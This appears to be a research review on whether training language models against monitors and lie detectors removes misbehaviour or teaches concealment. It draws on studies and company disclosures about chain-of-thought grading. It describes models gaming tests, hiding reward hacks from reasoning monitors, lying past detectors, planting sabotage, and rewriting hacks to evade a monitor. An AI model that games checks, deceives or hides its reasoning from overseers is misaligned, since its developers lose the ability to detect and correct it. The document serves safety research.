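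Several different monitors, like a mixture of fungicides, work best when they fail independently. But a farmer can see diseased leaves when a mixture fails, whereas a developer who has trained on every monitor has no way left to detect that they have all failed together. Training on a set of monitors is therefore safe only if at least one other detector is kept out of training.

It would also help if findings expired after certain events rather than after a fixed time. A monitor's measured catch rate should expire when developers start training against the monitor, because the rate can fall quickly from then on. For a test that developers consult but don't train against, the expiry could depend on how many decisions they have based on it.

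Refuges don't carry over to AI training, because they depend on resistant insects mating with susceptible ones, and a model's attempts at a task have no equivalent process. If developers switched off the monitor's penalty for half the tasks in the coding example, hidden shortcuts would make up 17% of attempts by time 6 instead of 20%, but open shortcuts would make up 17% instead of 1%. The monitor could catch more shortcuts, but mainly because the model would be cheating more.

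## Whether training against a detected behaviour removes it or hides it

OpenAI has run an experiment much like the coding example. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained the company's most advanced model at the time to write code that passes automatic tests, and used an older model, GPT-4o, as the monitor. They first measured how well the monitor worked when its output did not affect the reward.

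During training the model found two hacks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip tests. Once the researchers knew about these hacks, they could find them with a simple text search and count how many the monitor had missed. The monitor caught 95% of the hacks when it read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, but only 60% when it saw the actions alone.

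Both figures apply only to hacks that are easy to recognise afterwards. Baker and colleagues had found few other hacks in these tasks that the monitor missed, but they couldn't have counted any that neither people nor the monitor noticed.

### What happened when the monitor entered the reward

They then trained a less advanced model on tasks where it could edit the tests but was instructed not to. They rewarded one version of the model just for passing the tests, and another for passing them without triggering a monitor that read its reasoning. To measure cheating without relying on the monitor, they undid the model's edits to the tests and ran them again. They counted a solution as cheating if it had passed the edited tests but failed the original ones.

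The version that only had to pass the tests cheated increasingly often during training, but it did so openly, and by halfway through the monitor was catching nearly all of it. The version with the monitor in its reward cheated less and produced more genuine solutions throughout. It still cheated at a substantial rate, though, and the monitor caught almost none of it. The penalty removed some of the behaviour and hid the rest, much as it did in the coding example.

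The researchers also tried the same monitor as a filter, sampling solutions from a model until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions under this filter than the ordinary model did, and cheated no more often. From about a quarter of the way through training, however, its accepted solutions were increasingly likely to be cheats, while the ordinary model's cheating rate stayed low.

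This is the closest experimental counterpart to MacDermott's calculation, although the filter discards individual answers rather than whole models. The monitor remained useful for rejecting answers but stopped being useful once it was used to train the model. Filtering also had a drawback, because midway through training the ordinary model often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

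The experiment's generality is limited because the monitor in the reward saw only the reasoning, and the cheating was simple enough to need little reasoning. Baker and colleagues think more complex hacks would be harder to hide, though they expect better models to need less written reasoning to carry them out. They also point out that they could see when hiding began only because they had a separate measure of cheating. A developer with such a measure could stop training early and keep the improvement, but most kinds of misbehaviour have no such measure.

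### A monitor can weaken even if nobody trains against it

To blame a monitor's decline on its use in training, researchers need to know how it would have performed without that use. OpenAI's monitor did very well when it was kept out of the reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that monitors kept out of the reward don't always do this well.

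They trained small models on three kinds of task, each with a loophole. In the Python tasks, the grader used two tests that the model could see and ignored a third that it couldn't. In the maths problems, any negative number earned full marks. In the last kind, the model had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the grader checked only that the translation compiled. The researchers ran each condition three times.

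When the reward depended only on the task, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply in the maths and Lean tasks but not in the Python tasks. When the reward also included the monitor's verdict, the monitor's accuracy was even lower in maths and Lean, and it fell in Python too. Cheating still grew with the monitor in the reward, but more slowly. In the Python tasks, cheating declined for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps and then came back, and by then the monitor could no longer detect it reliably.

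So part of the decline in maths and Lean did not come from using the monitor. This counts against the view that developers can preserve a test by keeping it out of training. Some malaria parasites in Cambodia had survived a related drug before doctors there adopted dihydroartemisinin-piperaquine. Similarly, training for a high task score can make a monitor less effective before anyone has used it.

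The researchers made cheating easy to find. They first trained the Python model on examples of it, and the instructions for the maths problems hinted at the loophole. The maths problems were also very hard, and a comparison model solved each one at most 10% of the time. Nanda's argument for training on detectors depends on honest work being able to earn a competitive score, so it gives no reason to expect success on those problems. The Python tasks are a better test of his argument, because they were written for beginners and the model could usually have solved them honestly. Training against the monitor failed on those tasks too, but the model had already learned to cheat before that training began.

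A separate AI judge rated how completely the reasoning explained each answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. Putting the monitor in the reward raised the average rating from 0.8 to 1.7 in Python and from 2.1 to 3.3 in maths, while the monitor's accuracy fell. A developer who judged the reasoning by how thorough it looked would have wrongly concluded that the training had made the model easier to monitor.

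#### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues also tested a remedy based on mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about something else once the prompt is known. Suppose an ideal monitor wants to predict whether an output is a cheat. Reading the reasoning can raise its accuracy, compared with seeing only the prompt, by at most:

√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the fact of cheating. If I is 0.005, reading the reasoning adds at most 10 percentage points of accuracy, and if I is zero it adds nothing.

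Developers usually can't calculate I, because they don't know which outputs are cheats. The researchers therefore rewarded a related quantity that needs no such labels. For each output, they calculated:

ln P(output | its own reasoning) − ln(average P(output | reasoning) across 16 attempts)

If an output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20% on average across the 16 attempts, the result is ln 4, or about 1.4. If its probability is 80% whichever reasoning precedes it, the result is zero, because the reasoning made no difference.

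When they added this reward to the other two, the monitor stayed accurate in the Python and maths tasks. The model stopped cheating in Python and never started in maths. In Lean, it cheated less often but did not stop. The method needs careful tuning, since too strong a reward made some models worse at the task. Anwar and colleagues accept that a model could in principle earn the reward and still mislead a monitor. Changing the reward still largely prevented the monitor's decline in two of the three settings.

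### Honesty or evasion, depending on the detector

Training a model against a detector that misses few lies may make the model honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts given to a chatbot, a user's question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

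The researchers trained a simple lie detector on 5% of the examples. They then simulated reviewers who prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. By the formula that turned these scores into choices, reviewers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, which does not match its own scores.)

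They used these choices to train a language model in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other trained the model on the fixed pairs of answers, without having it generate any of its own.

With reinforcement learning, the result depended on the detector's catch rate. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers. When the catch rate was below about 70%, the model lied in more than 85% of its answers, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies at the setting used in training.

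The scores show that this was selection. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie picked at random earns on average:

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This exceeds the 1 point for honesty only if t is below a third. One detector in the study caught 57% of lies, so a random lie would have earned 0.29 points on average. Yet the model trained against it lied in 93% of its answers, so its lies can't have been a random sample of the original ones. Training had favoured those the detector missed.

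The model that learned from fixed pairs lied in under 25% of its answers at realistic catch rates. It had far less opportunity to find lies that worked, so training had less variation to select from. Developers may still be reluctant to rely on this method because models that learn from their own attempts usually perform better.

A strong KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, also helped. At a catch rate of about 70%, increasing the penalty reduced lying towards zero, while with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a catch rate of 91%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave doubt that a strong penalty is practical for the most advanced models, since developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak penalties.

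Raising the detector's catch rate from 68% to 91% meant letting it wrongly flag 1 in 100 truthful answers instead of 1 in 1,000. If a person has to review every flag, a company that wants to save money will choose the less sensitive setting, which is more likely to produce a dishonest model.

The evasion was partial. Many of the deceptive model's answers still scored as more suspicious than truthful ones, but not high enough to trigger the detector. A lower threshold would have caught many of them, but with more false alarms. As with a lower breakpoint, this works only if the developer has kept the raw scores.

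The study used one set of examples and a model that already had some honesty training. The detector also read the internal states of the original model, not those of the model in training. Training could therefore change the answers but not the original model, so the study does not answer Nanda's question about what training does to a model's internals.

### Two results in which monitoring held up

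The clearest example of a model failing to learn to hide its behaviour comes from Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve programming problems while secretly planting a flaw in the code, and they rewarded it for flaws that worked and went unnoticed. One monitor checked the code and another checked the reasoning. The researchers then gradually raised the model's reasoning limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) and measured whether its sabotage became more successful.

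Extra reasoning gave the model an advantage when it had trained against either monitor alone. It gave no advantage when the model had trained against both, because each monitor caught what the other missed.

The Anthropic and OpenAI experiments test different kinds of misbehaviour, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Editing a test takes little thought, so OpenAI's model could leave its plan out of the text with almost no loss in performance. Sabotage that benefits from long reasoning is harder to carry out when that reasoning has to look innocent. The Anthropic experiment is therefore reassuring about misbehaviour that requires a lot of written reasoning, but it provides little evidence about simple shortcuts.

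The test is demanding because the researchers deliberately trained the model to avoid detection, which a company would not normally do. But it is also weak, because it used several orders of magnitude less computing power than a company's own training runs, and Sonnet 3.7 is several versions behind the Claude models of 2026. Anthropic does not treat the result as a reason to start training against reasoning monitors.

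Ordinary training can even make a model easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. They added hints to questions and tested whether a monitor could detect from the reasoning when a hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags by the share of other answers that it does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

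The score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, with the largest gain from exercises in following precise instructions and the smallest from science questions. Progress then slowed, and the models trained on maths fell 0.04 below their early peak. The early gains may be overstated, because the researchers compared the starting model with the best result from those 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements is usually partly luck.

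The difficulty of the training problems mattered too. One model's average score was 0.39 after 400 steps on easy maths problems, but only 0.21 after the same training on hard ones. That fits the poor results Anwar and colleagues got on hard maths, although their problems also had a loophole.

Xiong and colleagues warn that their measure could be falsely reassuring. Models that scored higher showed more attention to the question, which contained the hints, but no more attention from the answer to the reasoning. A model might therefore reveal hints more reliably without its reasoning having more influence on its answer. To check, they changed the end of the reasoning and tested whether the answer changed to match. The two measures agreed well for one model and less consistently for the other.

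### When the rewards conflict

A distinction proposed by Kaufmann and colleagues explains some of these differences. Developers can reward a model's final output and, separately, its written reasoning, and the two rewards may be aligned, independent or in conflict (cited in Zhou and Tao, 2026, *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*).

The reward for the reasoning and the reward for the task are aligned when reasoning that scores well also helps with the task. A reward for correct steps in a proof is an example, since correct steps lead to correct answers. The two rewards are independent when the model can describe what it is really doing and still earn both. A rule that the reasoning must be in French would be an example, provided the monitor understands French. The rewards conflict when the model loses reward for describing the behaviour that earns the most on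 the task. Training gives the model an incentive to leave its real plan out of the text only in this last case.

In OpenAI's second experiment, the rewards clearly conflicted. The model earned task reward by editing the tests and lost reward by writing about it, so it kept editing the tests and stopped writing about it. The monitored runs of Anwar and colleagues had the same conflict and much the same result. Xiong and colleagues rewarded nothing about the content of the reasoning, so there was no conflict, and monitoring mostly improved.

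A monitor can also become less accurate without conflict. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded only the task, there was no conflict, but the monitor still became less accurate in two of the three settings. Conflict doesn't always cause a decline, either. Anthropic's model had every incentive to use hidden reasoning but didn't learn to. In the lie-detector study, undetected lies earned more reward than the truth in every condition, but the model became honest when the detector was good enough. Conflict creates an incentive to hide, but whether the model learns to do so depends on what it can do, what it tries and how often the detector catches it.

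The distinction is also hard to apply in advance. Penalising talk of cheating creates no conflict if honest work is the best way to earn the task reward, but creates one if the task has a loophole. A developer who knew about the loophole could close it. Monitors are most useful for loopholes nobody knows about, and in those cases the developer can't tell whether the rewards conflict.

### Does training on one test spoil the others?

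The AI equivalent of cross-resistance would be if training on one test made a model look better on other tests without making it behave better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared a test close to the training data with audits far from it.

Anthropic's test puts a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation reduced it to 3%, and a training set almost three times as large cut it to about 1%.

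On this test alone, the model seemed to have improved more than twentyfold. But the separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations, showed no reduction in misbehaviour. The training had changed the model's behaviour in situations like those in the test, but not much elsewhere.

The researchers then tried training data that looked quite different. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the assistant has no opportunity to misbehave. Training on this data lowered the test result to about the same level as the largest set of dilemmas had, with about 1/28 as much data, and also improved the audit results.

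Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. It was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

Training on the dilemmas spoiled the test, even though the training set contained only similar scenarios, not the test's own. A developer who wants to keep a test informative therefore has to keep similar scenarios out of training too. But the audits could still detect the misbehaviour. This is evidence that cross-resistance occurs between similar tests but not between very different ones.

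The experiment also raises a third possibility, that the model may simply have learned to behave well in one kind of situation. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it was concealing bad intentions during the test. As with hidden misbehaviour, though, the developer can no longer infer much about other situations from a good result on that test. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

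The evidence is mixed on probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal states. In one study, freshly trained probes still worked on models that had been trained against earlier probes. But Zhou and Tao cite other work in which models that learned to evade one probe also evaded probes they had never been trained against.

### The experiment that would settle the matter

A single training run is weak evidence, because whether a model ends up cheating can depend on chance. Zhou and Tao trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with a loophole, changing only the random seed between repeat runs. Two of their monitors estimated how early the model had settled on its final answer, since settling early can be a sign of a shortcut. They did three training runs with each monitor's score in the reward.

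By the end, the median suspicion score was zero in all six runs, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told the runs apart. The actual share of cheating was 16%, 88% and 94% with one monitor, and 9%, 13% and 93% with the other.

A third monitor failed for a different reason. It had passed a check before training, but during training it read the model's internal states at a different point from the one checked. Its score was close to zero from the first recorded step, and all three runs ended with at least 95% cheating. The monitor had never worked at that point, so its failure was not decay. Without a reading from the start of training, the failure would have been easy to mistake for selection.

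A decisive experiment would start with a model that sometimes misbehaves without researchers having induced it, and train it in three ways. One set of runs would reward only task performance, another would add a penalty from a monitor, and the third would use the same monitor only to discard bad results. The researchers would also vary the share of training that the penalty affects, since a small share can be exposed by mistake, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses.

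Before training, they would measure what the monitor misses, to have a baseline. Throughout training, they would check the model's behaviour by some means that doesn't involve the monitor, and they would run several very different detectors whose results never affect training. The possible explanations predict different patterns when the penalised runs are compared with the runs that reward only the task:

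| Explanation | Actual misbehaviour | Catch rate of the monitor in the reward | Catch rate of the other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty removes the behaviour | Much lower | About the same | About the same |
| The penalty hides it from one monitor | Similar, or lower only at first | Lower | About the same |
| Hiding spreads to other detectors | Similar, or lower only at first | Lower | Lower |
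| Ordinary training weakens the monitor | Similar | Falls equally in both sets of runs | May fall equally in both sets of runs |

Real results would probably mix these patterns, as OpenAI's did, so the size of each effect would matter more than which row fits best. The runs would also give an estimate of R, the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of good models to undetectably bad ones.

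The experiment would need many runs. Zhou and Tao note that with three runs of each kind, even a perfect split between cheating and honest runs could be chance (p = 0.1). With four of each, a perfect split would be statistically significant (p = 0.03). But if hiding appeared in two-thirds of the penalised runs and one-third of the others, researchers would need about 35 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That many runs would be affordable for small models but very expensive for the largest ones.

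If the penalty reduced cheating, it would also make the monitor's catch rate harder to measure. At a cheating rate of 2%, 1,000 attempts would contain only about 20 cases. If the monitor caught 10 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

The independent check on behaviour is the hardest requirement to meet. Researchers can undo a model's edits to a test and see whether its code still passes, but they have no comparable way to find out whether a model is secretly working against its developers. The experiment could therefore settle the question for cheating that is easy to verify. Applying the answer to scheming would mean assuming that training affects both the same way.

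## How much training pressure it takes: accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In 2026, three AI companies disclosed that they had accidentally let graders read models' written reasoning during training. They had meant to keep the reasoning out of the reward so that it would stay useful as evidence. The accidents affected different shares of training and involved different kinds of grader, so together they offer some field evidence about dose, meaning how much training pressure it takes before a model learns to leave things out of its reasoning.

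### Google's small run

The clearest effect came from a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's reasoning. During the run, hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

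Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. The hacks it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the hacks it discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. That 10% fall is far smaller than the 61% fall in wording about hacking, so the model may have discussed its hacks more briefly, or stopped discussing hacks it considered and rejected. Anyone who judged the model by this wording would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

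In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This run is a control, like an unsprayed plot in a fungicide trial. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also make reasoning less informative, as it did in two of the three kinds of task that Anwar and colleagues studied. But if training alone had caused the fall in wording, the fall should have appeared in both runs.

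The comparison does not show that the exposure also caused the 26% rise in hacking, because models often hack more as training continues, and two runs can differ by chance, as Zhou and Tao's repeat runs did.

Google's models may be unusually quick to learn to leave things out of their reasoning. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher on this than any current model, but nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not exist yet. A model that can easily leave a word out on request may need less training to leave it out for a reward, so the same exposure might affect another company's model less.

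### How OpenAI looked for damage

In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL). It had built a system to detect this mistake automatically and used it to scan earlier training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. The graders involved scored 1.5% of training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking and under 3.8% for the worst-affected model.

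OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

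A flat score is easier to interpret because OpenAI had tracked the score before. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues tracked it over two frontier training runs and found no material decline. If ordinary training usually raised the score, a flat score could have concealed some damage. OpenAI has since released many of the tests, so other developers can track the same measure, and has added results to its published reports on models from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

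OpenAI also described experiments that put pressure on the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model, and the researchers found no change in the properties of the reasoning they examined.

### What the null result leaves open

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research saw a draft of OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. A large, easily measured loss of monitorability is now unlikely, and the remaining concern is about things a model seldom writes.

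Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader lowered its reward only in those cases. Those cases would make up 1.5 in 100,000 samples. The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is an arithmetic error. The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of such goals, or something similarly concerning, at about 3%.

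OpenAI's comparison of graders could have missed an effect this small. Even two graders that can't see the reasoning will sometimes disagree if their instructions differ slightly. Redwood Research notes that if they disagreed 3% of the time, the comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of scores.

One per cent could still be a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of those were in affected samples, and the reasoning changed the score in 1% of those samples, it would have influenced the reward on 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI keeps the true scale secret for commercial reasons, but even a tiny fraction of the run might involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines.

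The review's reasoning amounts to a rough formula:

effective dose = amount of training × share exposed × influence of the reasoning on the reward

It assumes that these factors multiply, as they would under a basic policy gradient with small steps. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but expects the companies' training teams to know more.

OpenAI's deliberate experiments partly address this worry because they used more affected samples. The reviewer finds them compelling for the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But other properties could change at different speeds, and a rare admission of bad motives may be one of the easiest things for a model to drop. The reviewer would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments on such properties.

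Even if the model had learned to leave out such admissions, its reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful plan while it was carrying it out. The main loss would be evidence that a model had bad goals before it acted on them. That evidence also matters for later models, which may learn from the transcripts of earlier ones.

The null result is also more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but it still makes some claims without sharing the evidence. The reviewer considers the analysis very reasonable if the missing details are favourable, but not at all convincing to someone who suspects selective reporting.

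### Repeated exposure at Anthropic

Anthropic's accident affected a larger share of training. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, or attempts at a task, used to train Claude Mythos Preview. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems.

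The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Opus 4.7, exposure occurred in 7.8% of episodes, according to a comment on Redwood Research's earlier post about the accidents. Anthropic reports roughly 0.1% for Opus 4.8.

Showing a grader the model's reasoning creates training pressure only if the reasoning affects the score. One commenter argued that the exposure probably had no effect because a program that checks a finished task doesn't use the model's reasoning. But Anthropic says that preference models, which rate the quality of responses, sometimes saw the reasoning too. These could easily give a model a lower score for writing that it planned to cheat. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

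Redwood Research's main criticism was that Anthropic kept making this kind of mistake. A separate error had already exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Before that, graders had been able to see Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on whether to avoid this.

The post argues that someone who inspected 100 random grader inputs would probably have noticed the larger error if they knew what to look for. With 8% of episodes exposed, a sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one exposed episode. With 1.5% exposed, as for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the chance is 78%, and with 0.1% it is under 10%. A more sensitive check is to change only the reasoning in a transcript and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching these errors would have taken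 a couple of person-weeks to build.

The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, shortly before OpenAI disclosed its own accident. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on reading the model's reasoning, so preserving it had not been a top priority.

#### Does more exposure go with more hiding?

The Claude models allow a rough comparison. In SHADE-Arena, a test of covert behaviour, a model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and must complete both without arousing a monitor's suspicion. In the version below, researchers tell the model that the monitor will read its reasoning.

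| Model | Episodes exposed in training | Attempts whose reasoning mentions the side task | Side task completed undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 8%, by Redwood's account | 99% | Near 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8%, by Redwood's account | 99% | Near 0% |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | 21% | About 4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | 77% | About 1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 93% | Just over 1% |

Exposure explains these differences poorly. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had almost the same share of exposed episodes, yet Opus 4.7 mentioned the side task more than three times as often. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it almost every time despite their exposure. Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five models, and capability may matter more than exposure. Opus 4.8 had lower exposure than Opus 4.7 and mentioned the side task more often, which fits an effect of exposure, but so much else changed between the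 two models that this is weak evidence.

Anthropic also tested how well its models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. This ability peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, then declined in Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.7 had nearly as much exposure as Mythos Preview, the decline began before exposure fell.

Recent Claude models scored about the same on another test of monitorability, from OpenAI's monitorability suite. It uses maths and physics problems with known solutions and checks whether the reasoning mentions a step that the model must have used. But hiding a theorem gains a model nothing, so a model could do well on this test and still have learned to leave cheating out of its reasoning. Anthropic also ran tests that change the question and check whether the effect of the change shows up in the reasoning, but the changes affected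 recent Claude models too little for the results to be informative.

A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested a better comparison. The error affected office work but not software engineering, so researchers could compare the same model's reasoning in the two kinds of task, with everything else about its training held constant. They would still need a baseline from an unexposed model, since models may naturally write about office work and software differently. If the habit of silence spread to every kind of task, this comparison would miss it.

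Accidental grading may not be the main influence on Claude's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's, but mostly for reasons other than accidental grading. Claude sometimes thinks in its visible answers, so training that rewards polished answers can carry over to its private reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, and also says that its models learn early in training from transcripts of older models, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

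### Comparing the doses

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1.5% of samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking; under 3.8% at worst | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview; 0.1% for Opus 4.8 | A small run with direct pressure on the reasoning |
| What lowered the reward | Whatever the graders disliked, though seeing the reasoning barely changed their scores | Varied by task; some graders judged the whole response | Reward hacking |
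| What the company measured | Grader scores and average monitorability | Covert behaviour, control over reasoning and average monitorability | The share of hacks left unmentioned |
| Comparison | A rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant | Other Claude models | A similar run without exposure |
| Finding | No clear loss | Effect unknown | More hacks went unmentioned |

Google's penalty targeted the same behaviour that its researchers later counted, so the run combined strong pressure with a sensitive measurement. OpenAI's graders reacted weakly if at all, and its main measurement was a broad average. The different results are therefore compatible, and they don't show that frontier models resist pressure that would change smaller models.

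The log-odds model gives a rough idea of how exposure and length of training might combine. In Google's run, the odds that a hack went unmentioned grew by a factor of 4.5, a rise of 1.5 in the log-odds. Assume that the grader saw the reasoning in every attempt, and that the rise is proportional to both the share of attempts exposed and the number of training steps. Starting from 11.2%, the unmentioned share would then end up as follows:

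| Share exposed | Same length as Google's run | 10 times as long | 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 12.8% |
| 1.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 55% |
| 8% | 12.5% | 30% | Nearly 100% |

If the graders react as strongly as Google's did, a small share of exposed samples that is harmless in a short training run therefore becomes serious in a very long one. If they react only 1% as strongly, exposing 1.5% of samples would raise the unmentioned share to just 11.4%, even in a run 100 times as long. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that judging the effect of a given percentage of exposed samples requires knowing how long training lasts and how strongly the graders react.

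Anthropic found a similar dose effect without any training. It gave Mythos Preview transcripts of reward hacks that one of its monitors reliably caught, and asked it to rewrite them to look less suspicious. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough to raise a serious alarm. With up to 50 rewrites and access to the monitor's explanations, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that level. Anthropic considers the 50-rewrite test unrealistically harsh because it does not train against the monitor. But the experiment shows that a monitor that withstands one attempt to evade it can still fail after many.

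### Early resistance or no effect?

OpenAI's monitorability score stayed flat. The accident may have had no effect, or the model may have only begun to change, much as a drug still looks effective while resistance is rare. A penalty can even appear to help at first, as it did for Baker and colleagues.

For monitorability in general, the better explanation is that there was no real effect. The graders' scores barely depended on the reasoning, the one rerun matched the original result, and larger doses did not change the properties that OpenAI tested. For rare admissions of bad motives, the evidence fits both explanations.

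If this was an early phase, it should have stopped in the affected models when their training ended. But the next model may learn from the old one's transcripts to leave the same things unsaid, and small exposures could then add up across generations. This is more of a concern for Anthropic, because its error persisted through several models.

OpenAI could tell the two explanations apart by measuring how often a model mentions a particular kind of misbehaviour when it is known to have occurred. It would need to run the same tasks on versions of the model saved before, during and after the exposure, and on a version whose graders never saw the reasoning. If this were an early phase, the log-odds that the model doesn't mention the misbehaviour would rise steadily in the exposed version but not in the unexposed one. If the accident had no effect, the log-odds would follow the same line in both.

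Some misbehaviour would be too rare to measure easily. If the share of transcripts in which a model admitted to bad motives fell from 0.1% to 0.05%, researchers would need about 47,000 transcripts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At the starting rate, an automated judge that wrongly flagged 1% of transcripts would produce about ten false alarms for every real admission, so people would have to check the flagged transcripts. Researchers would also need other evidence of the model's motives, because admissions would fall whether the model was hiding a motive such as seeking power or no longer had it.

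Redwood Research suggests measuring the dose directly, as the average difference between the rewards from graders that can and can't see the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. OpenAI could then train copies of the model at several higher doses and use the results to estimate the accident's effect. If exposure in every sample had the same effect as in Google's run, about 40 hacks from each version would be enough to detect it. Detecting the change predicted at 1.5% exposure, from 11.2% to 11.4%, would take about 300,000 hacks from each version. If even the highest dose had no effect on the admissions that worry Redwood, the accident almost certainly had none either.
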